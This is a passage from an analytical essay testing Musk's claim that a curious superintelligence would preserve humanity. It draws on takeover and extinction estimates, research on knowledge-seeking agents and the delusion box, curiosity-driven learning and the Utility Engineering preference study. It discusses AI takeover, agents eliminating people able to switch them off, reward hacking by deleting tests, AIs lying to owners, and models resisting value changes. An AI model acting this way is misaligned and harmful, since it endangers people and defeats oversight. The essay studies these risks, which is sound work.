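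With linear returns, the advantage disappears. If twice as many robots are twice as interesting, people add $wf$ and the robots lose $f$, so $w$ has to be greater than 1, however small $f$ is. People would have to be more interesting than the best thing the AI could do with the same energy. A mind that valued every new truth equally might have returns like these, because it could always find another by doing more arithmetic.

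Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. If it divides its resources equally among $N$ kinds, each as interesting as the next, the condition becomes

$$w>\frac{\sqrt{Nf}}{2}.$$

With a million kinds of robot, people have to be about one hundredth as interesting as a typical robot, a much higher threshold than before. With nine billion kinds, they have to be as interesting as the robots. Musk's argument therefore relies on the AI running out of good ideas for new things, which is odd to expect of a superintelligence.

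The calculation also assumes that the AI already has the Sun. A new superintelligence would have only what it could reach on Earth, where people occupy much of the land and use most of the electricity. If people needed half of the AI's resources, they would have to be at least about 41 per cent as interesting as robots for the AI to keep them, even with the square root. Earth becomes a small share of the AI's resources only after the AI has expanded into space, so people would have to survive until then.

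Several AI researchers think this early period is the most dangerous. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, so the first has a reason to get rid of them. Paul Christiano replies in the comments that a very powerful AI could guard against this with less than a trillionth of its resources. He is more worried about war between AIs. A delay of a few days would barely matter to the AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them wins, and an AI fighting such a war may not spare anything for people. Greenblatt adds the case of an AI so impatient that it would count a month's delay as a loss of more than one part in a million. That is less of a problem for Musk, because an AI that wanted to see what people became over thousands of years could hardly be so impatient.

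Outside such emergencies, a tiny motive to keep humans alive could be enough. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on all kinds of causes, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI that had seized power would have some such motive at perhaps 85 per cent. He still thinks half of humanity would die on average and extinction would be about 25 per cent likely, partly because the takeover itself might kill many people. Soares is much more pessimistic, because he thinks making an AI care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good values. Musk hopes curiosity will provide the small motive without anyone having to solve that problem.

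### More interesting than what?

Patel asked Musk whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk answered that we are more interesting than rocks. Patel pointed out that we might be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn us into, and Musk repeated that the AI would gain only a few identical robots. But thezvi objects that an AI can vary its robots if it dislikes identical ones.

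Patel allowed that the AI might leave people on Earth and give its million kinds of robot their own star systems. Musk could accept that. He would find it harder to deal with a rival that filled the same place as people, such as the intelligent lizard-people Alexander proposes. They would have cities, politics and music, and the AI could design them to be slightly more interesting than we are. People would then no longer add a new kind of species, and keeping both might be little more interesting than keeping only the lizard-people.

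Yudkowsky's essay includes a similar argument about trade. Arnault will pay someone $77 for a biscuit only if he would enjoy it more than he would miss the money and can't get one more cheaply elsewhere. The law of comparative advantage, from which some people take comfort, shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But it assumes that both countries will go on existing, and leaves out the possibility that the stronger one takes the other's land. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page written to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of horses after the car. A small number stayed useful, and people who loved horses kept others. The rest had nothing to offer that people couldn't get more cheaply from a machine.

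Musk could reply that humans, unlike the lizard-people, were not designed. An AI that studied its own creations would learn mostly about its own design, just as a historian who forged a medieval charter would learn nothing from it about the Middle Ages. Humans are the only known example of how a technological civilisation arises on its own. That makes us rare evidence for a mind that wants to understand the universe, and no designed species could replace that evidence, even if it were better than us in other ways.

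This seems to me the strongest reason to think curiosity might favour us over lizard-people, but much of the evidence lies in the past. The AI would find it in fossils, genomes and libraries, which it could keep without keeping any people. It might also treat living people as exhibits. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that it would be horrible if an AI valued us as historical relics. A curator's first concern is to keep the exhibits from changing, whereas Musk wants people to spread to other planets.

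### Fruit flies and happy rats

Even an AI that found people more interesting than anything else might treat them terribly. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander says, but the flies are rarely better off for it. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or it might find both interesting and make half of humanity happy and the other half miserable as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and poke them to see how they reacted. It might also be curious about different parts of us than we are. If fingerprint formation turned out to be more complex than everything people do with food, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

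Musk would presumably answer that he wants an AI that watches where humanity goes, and that an experimenter who keeps interfering never finds out where it would have gone. That is a fair point, and it is why field biologists try not to disturb the animals they watch. But the AI would need only one undisturbed population for this. It could leave a million people alone on an island and experiment on the rest, and it would learn more by comparing the two groups than by studying either alone.

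In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not a particularly efficient means of producing truths. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* adds that even if the AI wanted the kinds of truths that people tend to express, today's population would not be the most efficient source of them. The AI could breed more productive people, much as farmers breed cows for milk.

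The square-root calculation is a partial reply. People don't have to be the most efficient source of anything, provided that they differ enough from the AI's other sources and use few enough resources. But an AI that considers people worth 4.5 parts in ten billion of its resources still has to decide how to use that share on them. Each improvement to their lives, such as a forest to walk in or the freedom to refuse an experiment, uses resources or gives up information, and the AI has a reason to provide it only if it makes people more interesting. Some freedoms probably would, because free people do more varied things than prisoners and their inventions might surprise the AI. Curing someone's toothache seems less likely to make people more interesting.

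A curious superintelligence might also get bored of humans. Alexander mentions scientists who made colonies of very happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as leaving rats in containers of water to see how long they would struggle before they drowned. Alexander suspects that after a thousand years of human flourishing, the lizard-people would start to sound more interesting to the superintelligence.

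A better reply is that people, unlike rats, don't repeat themselves. A scientist who had watched humans for 200,000 years would not have seen an opera or a nuclear reactor, and would have been wrong to stop watching. People might go on producing novelties for a very long time, especially if they spread to other planets. A mind that thinks a million times faster than ours could find the wait for the next one very long. But keeping people would take so few resources that the superintelligence could do other things and check on us now and then.

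An AI uncertain whether it would need people again might also keep them after it got bored, because extinction is irreversible. It could get rid of people later, but it couldn't bring them back if they turned out to matter for some question it hadn't thought of. Unfortunately, this reason to wait doesn't require keeping very many people, or keeping them awake. When doctors eradicated smallpox, two laboratories kept frozen samples of the virus in case somebody needed them, and an AI could do the same with human embryos. If it had scanned everybody's brain and could rebuild people from the scans, extinction would be reversible, and the AI would no longer have this reason to keep anyone alive.

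### Copies instead of people

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans and vaporise the originals as unnecessary and inconvenient. It would use the scans to run many rough simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. The rough simulations might include people who were barely people, like the residents of the computer game SimCity, each of whom is just a set of preferences about traffic. Once the superintelligence had learned the general principles of intelligent life, it would lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a huge particle accelerator.

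By Greenblatt's figures, keeping humans as uploads might take a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve the Earth. Uploads would also be more convenient for research. A scientist studying what difference the printing press made has only one history to examine, but an AI with a good simulation could run the fifteenth century many times, with and without the press.

The forum essay *AI Needs Us?* argues that statistical substitutes for humans can miss the rare events and outliers that are often critical in a complex system, and that some questions can be answered only by checking against humanity itself. This works well against the SimCity version. An AI that had simulated Europe in 1900 with average Europeans would probably have missed Einstein. It would also need real people to test its simulations against until they had proved accurate, so it would have a reason to keep us for a while.

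The possibility that the AI could simulate humans in detail is a harder objection to answer. Even if human history is one of Wolfram's processes, whose outcome nobody can work out without going through every step, a simulation could go through those steps too. If the AI wants to know what human beings in general are like, it would learn more from a thousand detailed simulations than from one original.

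Simulations would not tell the AI what would have happened to us. However good the scans were, they would contain small errors that grow over time. A simulated couple would conceive a second later than the real couple and have a different child. Within a few generations the simulation would contain different people, and before long it would have different wars. An AI that wants to know how this particular history turns out has to keep the people in it.

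Musk treats the question of where humanity will go as one that any mind trying to understand the universe would ask. thezvi replies that the question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". An AI that only wants correct answers has a reason to make the world simpler, and killing everyone would make human history much simpler. This reason doesn't apply to an AI that wants interesting answers, so Musk's argument has to rely on interest rather than truth at this point. thezvi complains that Musk switches between the two.

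Even an interest in human history isn't quite enough. The AI also has to prefer our history to the thousands of equally eventful ones it could simulate. A mother whose daughter has moved abroad has a preference like this. She wants to know how her daughter is getting on, and she wouldn't accept news of a simulated daughter with a more exciting life. But her preference comes from love rather than curiosity. If Musk's AI has to feel something similar about humanity, then making it curious doesn't avoid the problem of making it care about us.

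### What happened to the chimpanzees

Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe, but we aren't expanding the range of chimpanzees. Musk replied that we have made protected zones for them and could have exterminated them all but chose not to.

Both statements are true, but chimpanzees have not done well under our protection. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (Wessling, Whiten and colleagues, 2025) reports that their numbers in Africa have fallen from a historical one or two million to fewer than 460,000, and that researchers predict a further decline of more than half over the next 75 years. *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives lower figures of about a million at the start of the twentieth century and between 172,000 and 300,000 today. The difficulty of counting chimpanzees in dense forest may explain part of the difference, but both sources report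 a decline.

Western chimpanzees have suffered the most. According to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, their population fell by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, to an estimated 52,800, and they have disappeared from three of the eleven countries where they used to live. National protected areas cover only 17 per cent of their range. People hunted them for meat and cleared their habitat for farms and mines, without setting out to exterminate them. Greenblatt expects something similar to be a main danger to humans, since an AI that had nothing against us might still destroy our habitat while building factories.

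Human curiosity has not saved chimpanzees either. Western chimpanzees learn from one another to crack nuts with stone and wooden hammers. Wessling and colleagues note that this subspecies, whose culture is among the best studied, is also at the greatest risk of extinction. At Gombe in Tanzania, Jane Goodall discovered in the 1960s that chimpanzees make tools. The animals there have been famous ever since, and they live in a national park. eTurboNews' *Tanzania's Iconic Gombe Chimpanzees Plunge Nearly 50 Percent Since Jane Goodall's Era* reports that about 150 of them lived there when she arrived in 1960 and about 77 in 2024. Disease has killed more of them than anything else, and settlements and farms surround the park. Their decline shows that a species can fascinate people for sixty years and still lose half of a famous population. It doesn't show that being interesting is bad for a species,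 since there might be even fewer chimpanzees at Gombe without the scientists.

The comparison may be unfair to a superintelligence, though. In Guinea, some people study chimpanzees and others clear the forest the chimpanzees live in, and neither group can tell the other what to do. A single AI in charge of everything could order its machines to stay off the land where people live, and it would give up much less by doing so than a poor farmer who leaves good land to the apes. If many AIs were competing for resources, the situation would be more like ours, with some of them curious about people and others building on people's land.

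There were fewer than 620 mountain gorillas in the 1980s. Deutschlandfunk's *Artenschutz* (2026) reports that intensive protection has allowed their numbers to grow again, while poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict have cut the number of eastern lowland gorillas by about 60 per cent in twenty years. A curious observer would probably find the two kinds of gorilla about equally interesting. Most of the people who protect mountain gorillas want them to exist, and presumably still would if there were nothing left to learn about them.

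## How curiosity-driven agents behave in theory and in experiments

Nobody has built a curious superintelligence, but computer scientists have described ideal agents whose only goal is knowledge and trained small programs rewarded only for surprise. This work gives some idea of how an agent with such a goal would behave, including how it might satisfy the goal in unintended ways and whether it would try to preserve itself.

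### An agent that only wants to know

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent whose goal is to explore its world completely, without a teacher to reward it. The agent starts with a list of all the worlds it might be in. Each is a computer program that takes the agent's actions and returns what the agent would observe. Every observation rules out the programs that predicted something else, and the agent chooses the actions it expects to rule out the most.

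This works only in a world without chance. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the agent may take noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, designed a successor without this defect. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out how it works:

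1. The agent gives each possible world $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$, which is its degree of belief that it lives in that world.
2. For each action, it works out how likely each observation $e$ is by averaging over the worlds: $\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$.
3. When it has acted and seen $e$, it updates every weight by Bayes' rule: $w'_\nu=w_\nu\,\nu(e)/\xi(e)$.
4. Its reward is the fall in its own uncertainty, measured as the Shannon entropy $H$ of its weights:

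$$IG(e)=H(w)-H(w').$$

The agent plans ahead to collect as much of this reward as it can expect, and nothing else counts.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a lake containing life and not containing life, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. It can test the water with a kit that is right 90 per cent of the time, or watch a broken television that shows one of four patterns at random. Testing the water raises the weight of one answer to 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and gives a reward of 0.53 bits. On the television, each pattern has a probability of one quarter whether or not the lake contains life, so watching it doesn't change the weights and the reward is zero. The agent therefore tests the water.

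An agent that seeks surprising observations, as the 2011 version does, would watch television. The test has only two equally likely results, which makes 1 bit of surprise, and the television has four, which makes 2 bits. The later agent in effect subtracts the surprise that would remain even if it knew which world it was in:

$$E[IG]=H(\xi)-\sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu).$$

| Action | Expected surprise | Part that is noise | Expected information |
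|---|---|---|---|
| Test the water | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Watch television | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

In a world without chance the noise is always zero, so the two kinds of agent coincide, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. A second test of the lake would bring only about 0.21 bits, and later tests would bring less and less on average. So this agent gets bored, much like Schmidhuber's observer.

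Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe another way surprise can mislead an agent. In their example, one action would reveal which of two possible worlds the agent is in, but has a 90 per cent chance of ending everything. A second action has a 50 per cent chance of ending everything and teaches the agent nothing. An agent that measures surprise without correcting for the chance of an ending scores the first action 0.432 and the second 0.5, so it takes the second. This is easily corrected by rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A bigger problem is that the ideal agents have to consider every computable world. Leike and Hutter prove that a computer could get ever closer to a nearly optimal plan, but there would be no way to tell when it had got close enough.

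Aslanides and colleagues therefore tested rough approximations in small mazes. One square of each maze gave a reward at random, with probability 3/4. When the agents knew the layout and were uncertain only about where this square was, the surprise-seekers found it and stayed there, because nothing else was still unpredictable. Once the information-seeker knew where the square was, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. When the agents were also uncertain about the layout, the information-seeker came across the reward square early, ignored it and explored over 90 per cent of the maze within 440 steps.

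The random wandering matters for Musk's argument because an information-seeker that expects to learn nothing more is indifferent between all its actions. If it expected to learn nothing more from people, it would have no reason either to harm them or to keep them.

### The delusion box

Many agents could get what they want by tampering with their own senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They ask which of four agents would use it.

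| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Forges those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Feeds itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Mostly leaves the box alone |

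For the reinforcement learner, the argument is a short calculation. Let $p$ be its degree of belief that the box works and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without the box, where the maximum is 1. If it uses the box, it can expect at least $p$. If it doesn't, it can expect at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$. So it will use the box once

$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that normally gets half the maximum reward will start once it is two-thirds sure that the box works.

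The prediction-seeker is the most awkward case for Musk because he has described truth-seeking as minimising error. An agent whose only goal is to make few prediction errors can achieve it by blinding itself, since a constant stream of zeros is easier to predict than the world.

The knowledge-seeker has the opposite preference. As Orseau explained to Muehlhauser, it can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. Once it has learned that there is a box, it can learn more only from the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue this but don't prove it. Their argument is about an agent that already knows how its world works, though they expect similar behavior from one that is still learning. The 2011 version can still be drawn to static, and Orseau concedes that this could well be called self-delusion.

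The ideal agent learns nothing from observations it wrote itself, but it has unlimited computing power and so knows at once what any program will do. A real AI would not know how a simulation came out until it had run it, so it could still learn from simulated people and might not need real ones.

There are other ways than curiosity to protect an agent from the delusion box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent can avoid deceiving itself if its goal refers to its model of the world instead of its raw observations. The model has to be accurate, because an agent that misunderstands its surroundings may harm itself by accident. If such an agent wanted people to exist, a film of people would not satisfy its goal. So developers don't have to choose curiosity over concern for people to prevent self-deception.

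### Survival, and everyone else

Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite their code, so that an agent may stop pursuing its goal or stop thinking altogether. In a simple case where the only alternative program always does the same thing, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward for as long as it lasts. A goal-seeker might first look for somewhere safe to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could do this by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, which would presumably include people able to switch an AI off.

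The knowledge-seeker protects itself too, because it has to stay intelligent in order to learn, and the danger makes it more timid. But it also has to keep meeting things it couldn't predict, which a quiet life in a safe place wouldn't provide. Orseau and colleagues prove that the 2013 agent also avoids traps it can't escape. Orseau's example is a place where the agent would observe the same thing whatever it did.

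These results give some support to Musk's view that a curious mind would not want a dull universe, but they leave open what would happen to anyone else. The formula does not refer to other beings, and people affect the agent's reward only through what it observes. Killing everyone would not put the agent in a trap, provided that the rest of the universe still responded to its actions in informative ways. Ring and Orseau's version rewards the agent only for what it knows at some distant date. Such an agent might spend centuries acquiring instruments and power before it studied anything, and people could be in its way long before it took an interest in them.

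Slightly more encouragingly, Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. So in principle, it doesn't have to create a world without people to learn what one would be like. But the proof covers only what the agent eventually believes, so it doesn't rule out destructive experiments before then.

### The noisy television

Practical programs can't consider every possible world, so their developers use cruder rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for getting their predictions wrong:

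$$r_t=\|f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\|^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture on the screen, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $\phi$ reduces a picture to its main features, and $f$ is the agent's prediction of the next picture's features. Familiar places become easy to predict and stop yielding reward, so the agent looks for new ones.

Burda and colleagues tested curiosity-driven agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, without rewarding the agents for points or telling them when a game had ended. Agents with learned features still scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, though in a few games a curious agent did worse than a random one. Another agent, given more parallel training, discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The researchers suspect that curiosity worked because designers arrange games so that players who look for novelty also make progress.

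For these agents, death was an event like any other, "to be avoided only if it is boring". They did avoid it, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game. Neither agent got points for winning, and each had a reason to keep the ball in play and therefore to keep its opponent in the game. This is close to what Musk hopes for, on a very small scale. But an agent would have had the same reason to keep playing against a wall that returned the ball just as unpredictably.

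In 2018 Burda and colleagues built a noisy television, which until then had been mostly a thought experiment. They put agents in a virtual maze of nine rooms, with a reward for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents trained only on this reward never found the room, while agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, the curious agents learned far more slowly, though some still reached the goal consistently after long enough training. The problem hadn't appeared in any of the games, and the maze was designed to produce it, so it is hard to tell how often it would arise otherwise.

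The ideal agent of 2013 doesn't get stuck watching the television because it can tell noise from its own ignorance, but a program with a limited model of the world often can't. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for improving its predictions instead of for getting them wrong, so that watching static earns no reward. This idea is very close to compression progress. The paper still describes exploration near such distractions as an open problem.

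The choice of reward would matter to people. An AI rewarded for its prediction errors would gain the most from people who behaved at random. If it were rewarded for improving its predictions instead, it would prefer people who were hard to understand at first but became more predictable with study, and it would have a reason to keep them at least until it understood them.

### Curiosity as a training aid

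Recent work applies these ideas to language models, often when training them to reason. Developers commonly reward a model when its final answer is correct, and *Count Counts* (2025) observes that models trained this way tend to repeat a few habits of reasoning. To counter this, it uses a small second network to estimate how often the model has already reasoned along similar lines, and gives extra reward for unfamiliar reasoning. Performance on hard reasoning problems improved significantly.

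*CDE* (2025) uses two signs of curiosity. As *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) explains, one measures how unlikely the model's words were by its own probabilities, and the other measures how much several estimates of how well it will do disagree. The method made models more accurate at mathematics. The experiments also revealed a "calibration collapse" in training, in which a model's confidence stopped matching its accuracy. *CDE* suggests that rewarding only the final answer may cause this, so a model can learn to get more answers right while its confidence becomes less reliable.

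*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards a model for taking reasoning steps to which it assigned low probability, but adds a penalty so that a few extremely improbable words can't dominate the reward. Without the penalty, the model might earn its curiosity reward by writing gibberish, which would be a small-scale version of the noisy television problem.

In all this work, curiosity is a means to something else. The model gets extra reward for exploring because exploration helps it find correct answers. For example, the phone-operating agent in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* looks things up when it is uncertain about an unfamiliar app, to finish the job its user gave it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that generating many different answers is not curiosity, and that agents should investigate. None of these systems is an interest maximiser, and we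 can learn little from their success about how one would treat people.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether machines share human curiosity. It finds that models and people choose different goals when they can decide what to learn. Choosing a goal isn't quite the same as finding something interesting. Still, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so one might expect them to pick up our curiosity if any machine did. When asked, a model may well answer that people are more interesting than Mars, since people often write that they are, but then choose something else to study.

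### Choosing between lives

Researchers have also tried to measure which outcomes language models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to say which state of the world it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options swapped, in case a model simply liked the first letter. They then gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, chosen so that the formula

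$$p_{12}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

came as close as possible to how often the model preferred outcome 1 to outcome 2. ($\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability, using the familiar bell curve.)

Larger models had more consistent preferences. Preferences are inconsistent when they form a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

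To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of them and fitted a curve for each group $X$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates from these curves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. They note that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if someone asks it outright. The method can also compare animal species, with the goat as a possible unit of exchange, but they emphasise the results about people and AIs.

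The ten-to-one figure may reflect only a slight preference. If two groups have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$. If the gap between $b_X$ and $b_Y$ is 0.23, one life in the favoured group is worth about 1.26 in the other when the slope is 1, and about ten when the slope is 0.1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore have an extreme exchange rate despite only a slight preference between the groups. The forced choice makes this worse, because a model can't answer that two outcomes are equally good, and its indifference shows only if its choices even out over many questions.

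Researchers also dispute whether the answers express values at all. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same method to study models' views on education, describes the question as open and mentions the common assumption that models merely reflect biases in their training data. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the preferences are too coherent for that. In their tests, larger models valued some situations as means to others, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the links between the situations unrealistic. This is evidence against the idea that the answers are incoherent. But training data could also teach a model to imitate somebody with coherent values, so coherence alone doesn't settle whether the model cares about anything.

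Even if GPT-4o did have these preferences, they would be weak evidence about a superintelligence. When a model answers "A", its choice has no consequences for itself or anyone else. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, but these still required only a written answer, and the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility just over 60 per cent of the time. Preferences can also change with training. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new scenarios. A superintelligence would have had different training, perhaps with interest as its goal. It would also have options that nobody has put to a language model. Even if we knew how it ranked Americans, Japanese and goats, we would not know how it ranked any of them against creatures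 it could design itself.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which would be bad if those values were wrong. But most larger models strongly disliked outcomes that gave AIs coercive power. Anyone who takes the exchange rates as a forecast of how a superintelligence will treat people should also take this much more reassuring finding as a forecast.

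## Whether seeking truth leads a mind to value people

Musk wants an AI that is truthful as well as curious, and in his interview with Patel he called truth absolutely fundamental. He said that a deluded mind can't understand the universe and will only think it does, which is hard to deny. But Musk also expects truth-seeking to be good for people, and whether he is right depends partly on what he means by truth-seeking.

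### Three things called truth-seeking

Within a few minutes, Musk used the idea of seeking truth for three aims. The first is honesty, or asserting only what one believes. He told Patel that forcing an AI to say things it doesn't believe could make it go insane and do terrible things. The second is accuracy, as he wants an AI to start from axioms that are as close to true as possible and to draw only the conclusions that follow, with the right probability. The third is acquiring truths, since he also said the AI has to be curious about everything in the universe.

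People often have accurate beliefs, honesty or curiosity without the other two. A good spy has accurate beliefs and lies about them. Someone can also be honest and repeat falsehoods because he believes them. A person who reads encyclopaedias all day may learn thousands of truths a year and still lie to his wife.

Musk's example of the danger of dishonesty is HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As Musk tells it, HAL was ordered to take the crew to a mysterious monolith without letting them know about it, and concluded that it had to take them there dead. But HAL's beliefs about the monolith were accurate, and their accuracy did not protect the crew. Permission to be honest would have removed this conflict, but it would not have given HAL any reason to care whether the crew lived. If they had been in the way for some other reason, HAL could have killed them and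 been honest about it.

Patel raised a similar problem about real training. Developers often reward an AI for passing a test, and it may learn to cheat, for example by deleting the test. He imagined an AI designing a SpaceX engine that no human could check. Musk answered that reality is the best verifier, because a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel objected that an AI could "lie to us while still being correct to the laws of physics". He was right, because a launch tests the AI's beliefs about rockets but not whether it has told its owners everything it put in this one. Musk also wants tools that trace an AI's reasoning and find where it made a mistake or tried to deceive. Those could make an AI much safer, but they would do so by letting people inspect the AI, not through its love of truth.

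Honesty and accuracy don't require anyone else to exist. An AI alone among the asteroids could have accurate beliefs about them and never tell a lie. Only the third aim, learning more truths, gives it a reason to investigate anything, so if truth-seeking protects people, it will probably be through that aim.

### Grains of sand

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He means it as an example of a goal very unlike ours. But an AI that simply wanted as many truths as possible might do something similar. In a bucket of $n$ grains, the number of distances between pairs of grains is

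$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\approx 5\times10^{11}\quad\text{for } n=10^{6}.$$

So a bucket of a million grains provides about 500 billion true statements, and kicking the bucket provides another 500 billion.

Philosophers who study knowledge use examples like this to argue that inquiry must aim at something besides truth. *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor, 2012) collects several versions. William Alston says that if we only wanted more truths, we could do no better than memorise telephone directories. Michael DePaul compares the true beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory, including the evidence for it, with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and one's own passing thoughts. Most people would rather have the theory.

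Treanor thinks this is a bad argument, because it counts sentences as if each contained the same amount of truth. "Affan has a daughter and a son" is one sentence, but it contains more truth than "Affan has a daughter". The difference isn't always visible in the grammar. Bertrand Russell pointed out that "Socrates is dead" is really two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he isn't now. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by passing the bottle round and counting the swigs. Learning how stars form may give us more truth than learning how far apart two grains of sand are. If so, preferring to learn about stars doesn't show that we want anything except truth.

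The bucket example partly supports him. All 500 billion distances follow from the positions of the grains, which can be written as three million numbers, so counting sentences exaggerates how much there is to know by a factor of more than 150,000. Three million numbers are still a lot compared with one sentence about clouds of hydrogen. Treanor could reply that the sentence about hydrogen applies to every star, but he doesn't offer a measure of how much truth a sentence contains, and a truth maximiser would need one. The most obvious candidates are entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, but both are highest for noise, and by either measure a heap of sand would be extremely rich.

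It may be better not to count every truth equally. Pritchard, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, argues that someone can treat truth as a fundamental value without valuing trivial truths as much as important ones. This sounds right for people, who already care about some subjects more than others. A developer who told an AI to value truth would still have to tell it which truths to value most.

An AI can't choose which truths to seek by truth alone, because a statement of a grain of sand's position can be just as true as the theory of evolution. Alston suggests seeking truths "about matters that are of interest or importance to us". If "us" means human beings, an AI with this goal would share our interests and presumably want to know a great deal about people. But its developers would have to give it human concerns, and Musk's proposal was attractive because it seemed to avoid that. If an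 important truth is instead one that explains many others, the AI would probably begin with physics, which hardly mentions people.

Even if the developers ranked truths about people above all others, and people were an efficient source of them, the AI might still treat us as scientists treat fruit flies.

### Could it discover that it ought to keep us?

A truth-seeking AI might come to value people in another way, if it is true that people ought to live. The argument has four premises:

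1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A truth-seeking superintelligence would discover these moral truths.
3. Discovering them would motivate it to act on them.
4. They require it to let people live.

The first premise is moral realism, which fits the common feeling that torturing somebody for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of philosophers specialising in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, a forum post that defends the argument, puts the probability of realism at 85 per cent.

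The post then argues that we may as well assume moral realism is true, since nothing matters if it is false. It gives this wager a 50 per cent chance of working, which raises its figure to 92.5 per cent. One commenter objects that a person can reject moral realism and still care very much if everyone dies. The wager is also irrelevant to what an AI will do, because although it might give us a reason to act as if there were moral truths, a superintelligence couldn't discover them if there weren't any.

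Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes one of the best-known arguments against realism. It starts from the fact that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Creatures that saw the danger of jumping off a cliff as a reason to jump left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they had reason to kill another man's children, and women might not hold it against them. Realists believe that moral truths don't depend on what anybody values, so they have to explain how those truths are related to the values that selection gave us.

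Street argues that if the selection pressures that shaped our moral judgements are unrelated to moral truth, we could reach that truth only by luck, like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Thinking harder wouldn't help, she says, because we can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, and selection influenced those too.

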